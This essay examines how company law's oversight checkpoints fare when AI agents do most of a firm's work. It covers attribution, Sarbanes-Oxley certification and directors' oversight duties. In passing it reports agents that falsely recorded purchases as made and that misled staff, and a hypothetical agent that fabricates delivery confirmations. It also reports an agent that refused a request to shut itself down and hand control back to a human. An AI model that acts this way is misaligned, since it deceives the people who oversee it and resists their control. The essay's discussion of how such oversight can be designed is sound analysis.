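# Corporate oversight rules that assume human employees and officers

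## What company law expects people to do

Company law and business regulation control what a firm does mainly by controlling what certain people in it do. An officer signs the accounts and answers for them. Directors owe the company loyalty and care, auditors examine its books, an employee who sees fraud may refuse to take part or may report it, and a pharmacist who breaks the rules of the profession can lose a licence. Each of these is a checkpoint, where the rules require someone to know, review, sign, refuse, report or answer for something. Legislators wrote most of these rules when only a human being could do these things.

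AI agents put in doubt the assumption that a company's employees and officers are human. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines these agents as systems that pursue complex goals by acting on their own, with only light or occasional human oversight. In a business, this means software that makes payments, orders stock or writes to customers without a person approving each step. A company could hand such agents nearly all its work and routine decisions while a few humans still hold the legal offices. In such a mostly AI-operated firm, some checkpoints would work as before, some would work badly, and some would have no one to staff them.

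### How a company acts

A company is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts, sue and pay fines, but it has no body or mind, so the law has to treat the acts of particular human beings as the company's own.

Company law gives roles to four groups of people. Shareholders own the company. They elect its directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but otherwise stay out of its management. Some shareholders have less say. Anthropic's *S-1*, the October 2026 prospectus for the AI developer's share offering, describes a class of stock, held mainly by business partners, that carries no vote except where the law requires one. The directors form the board, which has legal authority over the company and decides by vote. The board appoints the officers, senior managers such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the company day to day and can act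 in its name. Employees do the work that the officers assign.

The rules of attribution determine when these people's acts and knowledge count as the company's. Lord Hoffmann gave a much-used account of them in 1995 in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission*, a New Zealand appeal to the Privy Council in London. The first rules come from the company's constitution and the company statutes, under which a board resolution counts as the company's decision. Next comes the ordinary law of agency and employers' liability, which also applies to human employers. Under that law, the company must pay for goods that a purchasing manager orders within her authority, and it owes damages if a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian.

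Other statutes depend on what the company knew or intended, so a court has to decide whose knowledge the legislature meant to count. In *Meridian*, an investment manager used the company's authority to buy a large stake in a listed firm. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they held such a stake to disclose it, but the company's board did not know. The Privy Council held that the manager's knowledge counted as the company's for this purpose. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the duty for as long as its board stayed uninformed.

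Some of these rules apply to software without much trouble. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. A company whose AI agent orders ten thousand bottles will normally have to pay for them. Rules that depend on knowledge or judgment are harder to apply. Michael Siebecker, a law professor at the University of Denver, argues in *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that corporate law attributes decisions to directors, officers and employees who are expected to exercise discretion, and that this foundation "begins to crumble" once autonomous systems make the decisions. That goes too far for contract law, but it fairly describes rules like the one in *Meridian*, where the court could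 find that the company knew something only by finding a person who knew it.

### Explicit and silent requirements

Some rules explicitly require a human being. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being rather than a company or other entity. This requirement affects many large companies, because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered in the state, as Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The wording also leaves courts little room for interpretation. Putting an AI system in a role that the law explicitly reserves for humans requires changing the law. A draft Delaware bill attempts something close to that and would let AI agents manage a new type of company, but as of mid-November 2026 nobody had introduced it in the legislature.

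Other rules implicitly require a human. A statute protects an "employee" who reports wrongdoing, or penalises a false statement if the signer had "knowledge" that it was false. The drafters did not consider that software might do the job or hold the information. Statutes about AI can have the same gap. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, rests on a tacit assumption that regulators can allocate responsibility among clearly separate roles filled by humans. In their view, this assumption may be workable for conventional AI systems but becomes brittle when an agent acts and adapts by itself.

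When a rule explicitly requires a human, a company can comply by appointing a person who does very little in the role. When a rule doesn't specify this, a court must first decide what a word like "employee" covers. If the court decides it means only humans, the rule stops applying to most of what happens in a mostly AI-operated firm. If the court counts an AI agent as an employee, the company can satisfy the text while lacking what made the rule effective, such as a worker with a conscience and a reason to fear prison.

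### How much of the work AI already does

At least one large company already has AI do most of one kind of skilled work. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times the daily volume of 2024. Anthropic did not define a contribution, so the percentage does not show who wrote the difficult parts. Claude's share is lower on a broader measure but has risen fast. *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (ABC Color, 2026) reported that Claude by itself carried out 26% of the tasks involved in developing Anthropic's new models, up from 0% in February. By early November, the company believed AI was about to accelerate its progress drastically, according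 to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

None of this changed who holds legal authority. The prospectus that contains the code figure also lists the company's officers, who are all human. A firm can automate nearly all of its work without transferring that authority.

The clearest small example of the difference is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has run since April 2026. Andon Labs, the startup behind the experiment, signed a three-year lease and asked Luna to run a profitable shop there, giving it a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and recruited the staff (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves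 (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). By August the shop had made sales but no profit, and in September Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that it was losing money but its staff were content.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes such businesses as having no human decision-makers. This seems roughly right for ordinary trade. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog under the name of its AI agent, Luna, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to staff schedules, and states that no human approved them first. An AI agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because the transactions are small. But the founders had to sign the lease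 themselves, and Moneywise reports that the lab's staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Labs also legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgment alone.

That arrangement had its first serious test in August 2026, when Andon Labs dismissed a worker who had reportedly been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Headlines said Luna had dismissed the worker. The agent had done the management, some of it badly, but humans kept the power to end the contract. Stan gives the sequence from the conversation logs. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step. Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at the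 lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

We can only guess how soon larger firms will work like this. In June 2026, Petersson estimated zero years for a vending-machine business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care, because of differences in regulation and in how unpredictable the physical work is. He expects senior executives to remain with far fewer people beneath them, much like the mostly AI-operated firm described above. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his company opened a waiting list in late November for business owners who want AI to run their operations, as 유 (2026) reported in *AI로 카페·마켓 굴려본 안돈 랩스, '파이온' 대기자 모집…"사업, AI에 맡겨보실래요?*. Still, his forecast puts retail and health care only a few years away, and a legislature can easily take that long to amend a company statute.

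### An invented pharmacy

Andon Market is too small to face most of the checkpoints that apply to a large company, so an invented firm, Larkmoor Pharmacy, is a more useful example. Larkmoor is a listed company, incorporated in Delaware, that sells medicines online. It has seven directors and 12 employees, including a chief executive, a finance chief and one supervising pharmacist. It also has 3,000 AI agents, or 250 for every employee, all copies of one model. The agents answer customers, process prescriptions, order stock, pay suppliers and keep the books.

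On paper, Larkmoor has everyone the law requires. Suppose that one agent, handling a complaint, records that a batch of tablets seems to be twice the labelled strength, and the other agents go on shipping the batch for a week. Larkmoor made those sales, because its agents' contracts bind it. It is much less clear whether Larkmoor *knew* about the tablets. In *Meridian* at least a manager knew, but here the record was in the company's systems and no person had read it.

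### What a person supplies at a checkpoint

A person at a checkpoint contributes information, independent judgment, willingness to refuse or report, exposure to punishment, and testimony afterwards. These separate contributions are easy to overlook because in an ordinary company the same person supplies them all. An AI agent may supply some of them, occasionally better than a person would, and lack others entirely.

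Information comes first because the rest depend on it. People who work in a firm learn what it is doing, often by accident, as when a clerk opens the wrong invoice or a warehouse worker notices that the boxes are light. An officer who signs a report draws on what hundreds of these people have seen and reported. At Larkmoor the finance chief has 11 colleagues, and nearly everything she learns about the business comes from the agents whose work she is supposed to check. Agents can log every step they take, which no human staff would do, so the company may hold far more information than an ordinary pharmacy while its officers absorb less of it. The logs can also contain errors that someone reading only the logs would not notice. Lichtenberg reports that in a trial with about 25 journalists from *Fortune*, an agent supplied by Andon Labs lost track of several orders when many requests arrived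 at once, and recorded items as procured when it had not procured them.

Independent judgment means that a second person looks at a matter afresh. This is useful because the second person has different training, a different temperament and no stake in the first person's mistake. Three thousand copies of one model differ very little in these ways. If a forged invoice deceives the agent that pays it, it will probably deceive the agent that reviews the payment too. Anthropic's vending-machine trials hint at the problem, though they don't test it cleanly. In the first, in 2025, Claude ran a small office shop at a loss, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. For the second, Anthropic used improved models and better oversight tools, including another AI agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system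 then went to *The Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues, who recount both trials, do not separate the effect of the second agent from that of the better models. The second agent clearly wasn't enough to stop staff who set out to manipulate the system.

An unlawful scheme in a large company usually needs many people, any of whom may refuse to take part or report it. AI agents can have this willingness in some form. The agent in the *Fortune* trial turned down requests for firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that presented a request as officially sanctioned, but it also refused when one of the journalists asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Refusals are useful to the law only in the right cases, and the developer's training and the operator's instructions largely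 determine when an AI agent refuses. A few of 3,000 human employees will object to an order even if most go along, whereas 3,000 copies of one model with similar instructions are likely to all accept an order that one of them accepts. Luna's blog post mentions flagging a broken checkout tool to "the Board" at once, but reporting a fault to superiors is different from bypassing management to report to a regulator, and a company can simply leave its agents without any channel for doing that.

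The risk of punishment gives the people at a checkpoint a reason to take it seriously. An officer can lose her job, her savings, her right to run a company and, in the worst case, her freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose. Luna accepts responsibility in its post ("If this store fails, it's my failure"), but Andon Labs signed the lease, and the landlord will look to Andon Labs for the rent. Software may not need deterring, because its owner can correct it or switch it off, but somebody has to want to do so. Where the misconduct is profitable, a human executive needs the threat of punishment as a reason to act. At Larkmoor, 12 employees and seven directors could face personal punishment for the conduct of 3,000 agents that they barely observe. If the law punishes them only for what they knew, courts will often find that they knew nothing, but if it punishes them regardless, it may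 punish people who had no realistic way to prevent the harm.

Finally, investigators need someone to explain what went wrong. Human witnesses testify under oath, face cross-examination and risk prosecution for lying, and a junior participant will sometimes give evidence against a senior one in return for leniency. An AI agent can't take a meaningful oath and gains nothing from leniency. Its explanations may be unreliable even when nobody has tried to corrupt them. In the first vending-machine trial, Claude misled company personnel and at one point proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But an agent's records can be better than a witness's memory. The public knows from the logs that Luna needed prompting before it recommended the dismissal, whereas a human manager might have remembered the episode more flatteringly. The logs are useful only if they are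 kept, however, and Larkmoor would be in charge of keeping them even when it was the company under investigation.

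## Officer certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Larkmoor's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify what the company reports to investors every quarter. This duty comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Section 302 of the Act specifies what the two officers must certify, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of listed companies, enforces it through civil cases. Section 906 makes some false certifications a crime.

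### What the officers certify under section 302

Section 302, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), contains six numbered statements and applies to a company's principal executive and financial officers, "or persons performing similar functions". In the first, the officer certifies that she has reviewed the report. Reviewing it is no harder at Larkmoor than elsewhere, because the report is about the same length whoever kept the books.

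The second and third statements concern accuracy. In the second, the officer certifies that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact (roughly, one that a reasonable investor would care about) and leaves out no such fact whose absence would make it misleading. In the third, she certifies that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results. Both statements begin "based on the officer's knowledge", so she reports what she knows and does not guarantee the figures. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, keeps this qualifier and forbids even trivial changes to the certification's wording. Larkmoor's finance chief could explain elsewhere in the report that AI agents prepared the figures and that she checked very few of them, but she could not add this to the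 certification.

The fourth statement makes it harder for officers to claim ignorance. They certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed them so that material information "is made known to such officers by others within those entities". They also certify that they have evaluated the controls and reported their conclusions. The statute required the evaluation to take place within 90 days before the report. The SEC revised the certification in 2003, and officers now evaluate the controls as of the end of the period the report covers.

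The SEC's 2002 rule applies this statement to a wide range of information, including non-financial developments and risks in the business. If the batch of double-strength tablets was large enough to matter to investors, Larkmoor's procedures should have brought the agent's note about it to the two officers. The finance chief could have signed a false statement about the controls even if she knew of nothing false in the report. An alert from an AI agent would have satisfied the clause, since the word "others" does not seem to exclude software, but no agent alerted her.

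In the sixth statement, the officers report significant changes in the controls since the evaluation. An ordinary company almost never replaces its whole accounts department at once, but Larkmoor does something similar whenever it moves its 3,000 agents to a new version of their model. Neither the statute nor the 2002 rule deals with model updates, but if the agents operate the controls, replacing the model behind all of them would very likely be a significant change.

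### Fraud by "management or other employees"

In the fifth statement, the officers certify that they have told the company's auditors and the audit committee of its board about significant deficiencies in the internal controls and about "any fraud, whether or not material, that involves management or other employees" with a significant role in those controls. The officers must disclose even small frauds because a company that loses only $200 to a bookkeeper's theft can no longer rely on the records she keeps.

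If one of Larkmoor's agents invents delivery confirmations to meet a target, without any human telling it to, the officers probably have no duty to disclose this as fraud. The phrase "management or other employees" suggests people with jobs, and the agent has no employment contract or wages. Fraud also normally requires an intention to deceive, which a court would have to find in the software. If a manager had instructed the agent to invent the confirmations, the clause would apply because of the manager's involvement.

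The clause could arguably be read more broadly, since its purpose is to warn auditors about unreliable record-keepers of any kind. The SEC has also looked to function before, in its 2002 rule's treatment of unit investment trusts. These trusts are fixed portfolios of securities that nobody manages, so they have no officers to sign. Instead, the rule has people who perform comparable functions at the trust's sponsor, trustee or a similar firm sign. But those signers are still human, so the precedent does little to support the argument that software can be an employee. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail.

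The duty to disclose deficiencies covers part of the gap, because an agent that fabricates records is a flaw in the controls, but it applies only to significant deficiencies. An officer could class the invented confirmations as a minor software fault, have someone rewrite the agent's instructions and tell the auditors nothing. That would be a mistake at Larkmoor, because the other 2,999 agents run on the same model, and even a small deception by one is stronger evidence about the rest than a bookkeeper's dishonesty is about her colleagues. Congress could close the gap by adding automated systems to the clause.

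### Section 906 and the signer's knowledge

Under section 906, now section 1350 of the federal criminal code, the chief executive and finance chief certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law and fairly presents the company's condition. The certification is not limited to what the officers know, but the criminal penalties require knowledge. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. One who "willfully certifies" with the same knowledge faces up to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not define the difference. Courts often interpret willfulness to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, and few finance chiefs could knowingly sign a false certification without also knowing that doing so was unlawful.

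An officer who did not know that the report was wrong commits no crime under section 906. But criminal courts generally treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out.

Ignorance is a weaker defence in a civil case. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the SEC can sue officers for false certification under its own rule. The court reasoned that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant" (quoted in Posner, 2016). An officer who signs needs a sufficient basis for believing the certification is accurate. The court did not decide what state of mind the SEC has to prove. According to JD Supra, the majority cited an earlier decision holding that similar rules do not require intent, while a concurring opinion would have required knowledge or at least recklessness.

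Officers can also lose money when they have done nothing wrong. Under section 304 of the Act, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay their bonuses, share-based pay and profits from selling the company's stock over a 12-month period. The Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Jensen* that the misconduct need not be their own, as Simpson Thacher's *Rule 13a-14 Provides the SEC with a Cause of Action Against Executives* (2016) explains.

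### Sub-certification

Few officers of a large company could know enough on their own to certify its reports. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, in which managers sign for their own divisions and the two officers rely on those signatures when certifying the company's reports. The Act does not require this. Section 302 does not apply to these managers, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), so a manager who signs falsely mainly risks her job, unless she has also broken general fraud law.

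Lawyers have long been wary of sub-certification. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that it may shift responsibility to someone else or leave it unclear who is responsible, and that signatures from junior staff do not replace the officers' own diligence. Cooley's *SOX certifications* uses the SEC's allegations in a case about misleading performance figures to show that signers need to heed clear warning signs and question the sub-certifications they receive.

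Sub-certification can also discourage employees from reporting a superior's fraud, even though they are often the only ones who know about it. Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015), in *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, gave participants a scenario in which a superior had committed fraud and, in some versions, had also signed a sub-certification. Participants who read those versions felt less personal responsibility to report the fraud and were less inclined to do so. It made no difference whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its report with the SEC. The experiment measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they would do at work.

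At Larkmoor, most of the managers who would sign are AI agents. Officers learn something from a human manager's signature because she has seen her division's work. She can also refuse when asked to sign, and careful companies plan for refusals. An agent can produce a certificate whenever someone asks for one. It could attach more evidence than any human manager would, such as every account it reconciled and every mismatch it found, and this evidence might be very useful. But the certificate itself adds almost nothing, because an agent that has recorded a payment wrongly will probably certify that it recorded the payment correctly, and a second copy of the same model may well agree.

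The finance chief would do better to treat such certificates as output from the system she is meant to be checking. If the result from Lowe and colleagues carries over to software, a file full of machine-made assurances could also make her 11 colleagues less likely to mention something odd they notice. Or it could make them more likely to speak up, if people feel less bound to defer to an agent than to a boss.

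### How certification has performed

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty to taking part in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, and five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. Scrushy blamed his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs. In June 2005, a jury in his home city of Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him on every count.

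The verdict is weak evidence about the certification rule. Only one of the 36 counts fell under the Act, and jurors who did not believe that Scrushy had committed fraud were unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005), the Columbia law professor John Coffee said that a jury with some business experience in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. Earlier that year, another jury had convicted Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom even though he also claimed not to have known about the fraud at his company. In a shareholders' lawsuit, which required less proof than a criminal case, an Alabama judge sitting without a jury ruled in 2009 that Scrushy "knew of and participated in" the false reports and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion, as Claims Journal (2009) reported.

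Prosecutors failed to prove what Scrushy knew even with five finance chiefs as witnesses. Proving what the chief executive knew would be harder still at a company like Larkmoor. It has one finance chief, who would probably be a defendant too, and almost no finance staff whom prosecutors could persuade to testify in return for leniency. Prosecutors would have the agents' logs, which could show that an agent sent the chief executive a warning but would rarely show that he had read or understood it.

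Prosecutions are too rare to show whether certification makes accounts more honest, so economists have studied its effect on share prices, using an order that the SEC issued shortly before the Act. On 27 June 2002, the SEC told the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear to their recent reports or explain under oath why they could not. They swore "to the best of the officer's knowledge", according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Orders CEOs and CFOs to Certify Past Filings* (2002). Most of the companies had to file by 14 August. If investors learned anything new from the oath, a company's shares should have moved more than the overall market's movement would predict when its officers swore or failed to swear. Economists call this difference an abnormal return.

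Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that they counted as facing the August deadline. They found no significant price reaction for companies that certified or for those that did not, and called certification a "non-event". This may be because investors already knew which companies to distrust. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, points out that the companies that failed to certify were either bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

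*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reached the opposite conclusion. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between the buying and selling prices quoted for their shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about dealing with people who knew more than they did. The gains were larger for companies where an oath should have reassured investors most: those that were under investigation, had used Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, or had recorded revenue aggressively.

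Two other studies give some support to this finding. Hirtle estimated gains of 0.85% to 1% for 40 bank holding companies, whose assets outsiders find hard to value. Only shares in the banks that certified at least five days early rose significantly on the day they certified, so her estimate depends on the assumption that the first oaths also reassured investors about the remaining banks. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, studied 833 companies and found positive abnormal returns for the 816 that certified exactly as the SEC had asked. Their figures are hard to believe, however, because they report an average of 125 on a measure that should average about zero, with a spread of about one, if the oath had no effect.

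Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured the reaction. Griffin (2003), in a paper with David Lont that he sent to the SEC, found that share prices became more volatile around the order and the filings. Griffin and Lont argue that Bhattacharya and his co-authors missed this because they compared the important days with an average that included them and did not allow for earnings announcements made at the same time. These are good criticisms of the volatility test, but they do not show that certification raised share prices. According to Hirtle, Griffin and Lont also found no significant abnormal returns in a later version of their paper. Griffin thought that investors were uncertain about the new rules and possibly confused. Companies seem to have been confused too, since only 334 of the 695 that he and Lont counted as due in August had fully met the requirements by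 the day after the deadline.

The oath probably had a small effect, mostly at companies that investors already found hard to judge. Who signed may also have mattered, since Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found higher abnormal returns where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares and sat on more outside boards. Larkmoor's chief executive could have as much money and reputation at stake as those executives, so his signature might reassure investors equally well, even though he knows much less about what the company does. These studies all measure investors' confidence, which is useful only if the accounts are reliable.

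### Reading 54 million actions

If each of Larkmoor's 3,000 agents takes 200 logged actions a day, together they take 54 million in a 90-day quarter. A random sample of one action in every 10,000 would give the finance chief 5,400 records to read. At two minutes each, she would spend two hours reading every day of the quarter, including weekends. In 2002, the SEC estimated that the certification requirement would add five hours to the preparation of a foreign company's annual report, which would give her about three seconds per record.

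Suppose she spends the two hours a day, reads the whole sample and finds no mistakes. A standard statistical rule then lets her be 95% confident that fewer than about one action in 1,800 is wrong. At that rate, there would still be 30,000 wrong actions. Her sample is good evidence that the agents do not make mistakes constantly, but it does little to show that nothing serious has happened.

A small number of large false entries would probably escape her. If the agents recorded 500 rebates of $20,000 each that no supplier had agreed to pay, adding $10 million to profit, the chance that at least one would appear in her sample is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or about 5%. She could easily find them by checking every entry above $10,000. If the agents split the same sum into 50,000 rebates of $200, that check would miss them all, but her random sample would contain about five and almost certainly at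 least one. The two methods together are much better than either alone. She would still have to recognise a false rebate when she saw one, and its log entry may look normal, so she needs evidence the agents did not produce, such as the supplier's own statement or the bank's record of the payment.

After this work, the finance chief can truthfully say that she has read the report and knows of nothing false in it. She can also describe her tests and say that they found no errors. She cannot say that she knows the entries are right. The finance chief of a pharmacy with 3,000 human clerks could not say so either, but would hear about some problems without looking for them.

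A finance chief who unknowingly certified a false report would not go to prison for it as long as she had not deliberately avoided the truth. In a civil case under *Jensen*, she would have to show that she had a sufficient basis for signing. Having checked large entries against bank records would help her far more than having collected certificates from the software agents. No court has yet decided how much testing is enough when software keeps the books, so even a careful finance chief could misjudge it.

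### Possible changes to the certification rules

Congress or the SEC could require officers to certify the AI systems used to produce the figures as well as the figures themselves. The finance chief would state which model the agents run on, how the company tested it before letting it keep the books, and what changed during the quarter. The main objection is that few finance chiefs can judge an AI system. They would probably rely on the developer's assurances, which would amount to another sub-certification from people outside the company. Tests can also miss situations that come up later in use. But finance chiefs can easily find out whether the model changed, and auditors would want to know, so at least that part of the reform seems worth having.

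Regulators could also prescribe how companies sample and keep logs. In 2002 the SEC declined to require any particular procedure for evaluating controls and expected each company to develop one that suited its business. A new rule could require complete logs that the company cannot alter, along with random samples and checks of all large entries against outside evidence. Companies would object to the cost, and many would do no more than the rule required. Anyone who knew the threshold for large entries could keep false entries just below it, though the random sample would catch some if there were enough of them. The requirement to keep logs is easier to defend than any particular sampling rate, because nobody can investigate afterwards without logs.

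A more drastic change would make officers liable whatever they knew. Section 304 comes close to this for pay, but it applies only after "misconduct", and a court might not use that word for false entries an agent made without instructions. A separate SEC rule from 2022 avoids this problem. It has stock exchanges require listed companies to recover incentive pay that executives received because of misstated figures, whether or not anyone was at fault. This is fairly easy to justify, since the executives return money they would not have earned on correct figures. Fines or prison for an officer who could not have known are much harder to justify, although the responsible corporate officer doctrine in food and drug law already goes some way toward allowing them. Such penalties might also drive away careful candidates and leave the job to people willing to take the risk for a large enough fee.

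Lawmakers could compromise by writing the *Jensen* standard into the rule together with a minimum amount of testing. An officer who signed without doing the tests would be liable even if she knew of nothing wrong, while one who had done them would have a defence unless she noticed a warning and ignored it. Larkmoor's finance chief would then know how much checking the law required, but would have little reason to do more.

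## Directors' and officers' fiduciary duties

Certification covers only what a listed company tells its investors. Fiduciary duty is the main rule for how directors and officers run the company. It is the legal duty of someone who manages another's interests to act loyally and with care. Larkmoor's directors and officers owe this duty to the company under Delaware law. If they breach it, the company can sue them for its losses. Boards seldom sue their own members, so shareholders may bring the claim for the company in a derivative suit if they can show that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. Any damages go to the company, so a customer who took the wrong tablets has to sue Larkmoor separately.

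### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who votes for a merger without reading the terms may breach the duty of care, and one who steers a contract to her brother's firm may breach the duty of loyalty.

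Courts rarely make directors pay for bad decisions. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not judge whether a decision was wise if the directors had no personal interest in it, informed themselves and acted in good faith. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) explains that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" does not make directors liable if they reached it through a rational process or in an honest effort to help the company. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, which in Delaware means something close to recklessness. Even then, according to the State of Delaware, a company's charter can excuse them from paying damages, though it cannot excuse disloyalty.

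Larkmoor's board therefore took little legal risk when it handed the business to 3,000 AI agents. If the directors studied the plan, asked about error rates and honestly believed that the company would benefit, a court would not second-guess their decision. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, suggests that directors may also fall short of the duty of care by ignoring AI once its use is commonplace and it clearly produces better results.

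The business judgment rule protects decisions, however, and many corporate disasters begin with something the board never considered at all.

### The duty of oversight

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court heard a claim against the directors of a manufacturer whose employees had broken the antitrust laws without the board's knowledge. The court held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

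*Caremark* narrowed that holding. Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees, had to pay roughly $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff, and the parties settled. In approving the settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives senior managers and the board timely and accurate information. The board can decide how detailed the system should be, and the directors are not liable just because it misses something. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never attempting to set up a reporting system, shows the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen found no such failure at Caremark, which had internal audits, rules on contracts with doctors and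 a confidential hotline on which employees had to report illegal conduct.

Allen's account of the duty went beyond what he needed to decide, so it did not bind later courts until the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in 2006, according to H2O's *Stone v. Ritter*, an online casebook page. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to file reports of suspicious transactions. Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter* attributes the violations to an employee who did not follow the bank's existing procedures. The directors were not liable. The court said directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. It treated both as breaches of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse them.

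For years shareholders almost never won on this theory, but the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could at least get past a motion to dismiss. Three people died after a listeria outbreak in the plants of Blue Bell, a large ice cream manufacturer. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety and no procedure for learning about it, and that warnings reached management but never reached the directors. The lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was really complaining that Blue Bell's monitoring had worked badly. As Woodruff Sawyer explains, that court counted the company's systems for complying with food regulations, outside testing for contamination and management's reports on operations as monitoring. The Supreme Court held that none of this was an effort by the board itself to monitor food safety,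 which a company that makes only ice cream cannot neglect.

In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, had ignored sexual harassment at the company and had committed some of it himself. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own areas, act on "red flags" (signs of possible wrongdoing) and report them upward. Officers also cannot ignore credible evidence they receive of lawbreaking elsewhere in the company. Like directors, they are liable for breaching the duty only if they act in bad faith.

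On 1 March, however, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains, they had made a good-faith effort to respond to reports of misconduct. The shareholders then could not show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue Fairhurst, so the court dismissed the claim against him too. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) notes that this dismissal raises questions about how much weight the January opinion carries as a precedent.

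### How the test relies on staff

Directors and officers are liable under the duty of oversight for not trying to oversee the company or for ignoring what they knew, but not merely for being uninformed. This is reasonable for people who cannot watch everything, as long as their staff notice problems and report them. Allen wrote of a corporation "acting through its human agents", and he held that boards may assume their employees are honest unless the board has grounds to suspect deception.

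Employees supplied many of the warnings in *McDonald's*. They filed two coordinated rounds of complaints with the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A walkout in 30 cities followed the first round, and a one-day strike in 10 cities followed the second. Executives did not have to design a reporting system to hear about these complaints and protests. AI agents do not walk out, so someone at Larkmoor has to design a way for their warnings to reach the board.

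Larkmoor's board can still receive warnings from outside, through regulators' letters and injured customers' lawsuits. Petrin gives the example of Meta and Alphabet, whose boards could hardly ignore the harms of their platforms after a jury found the companies liable for them. But a case usually reaches a jury years after the harm began.

### Human directors and the reports they rely on

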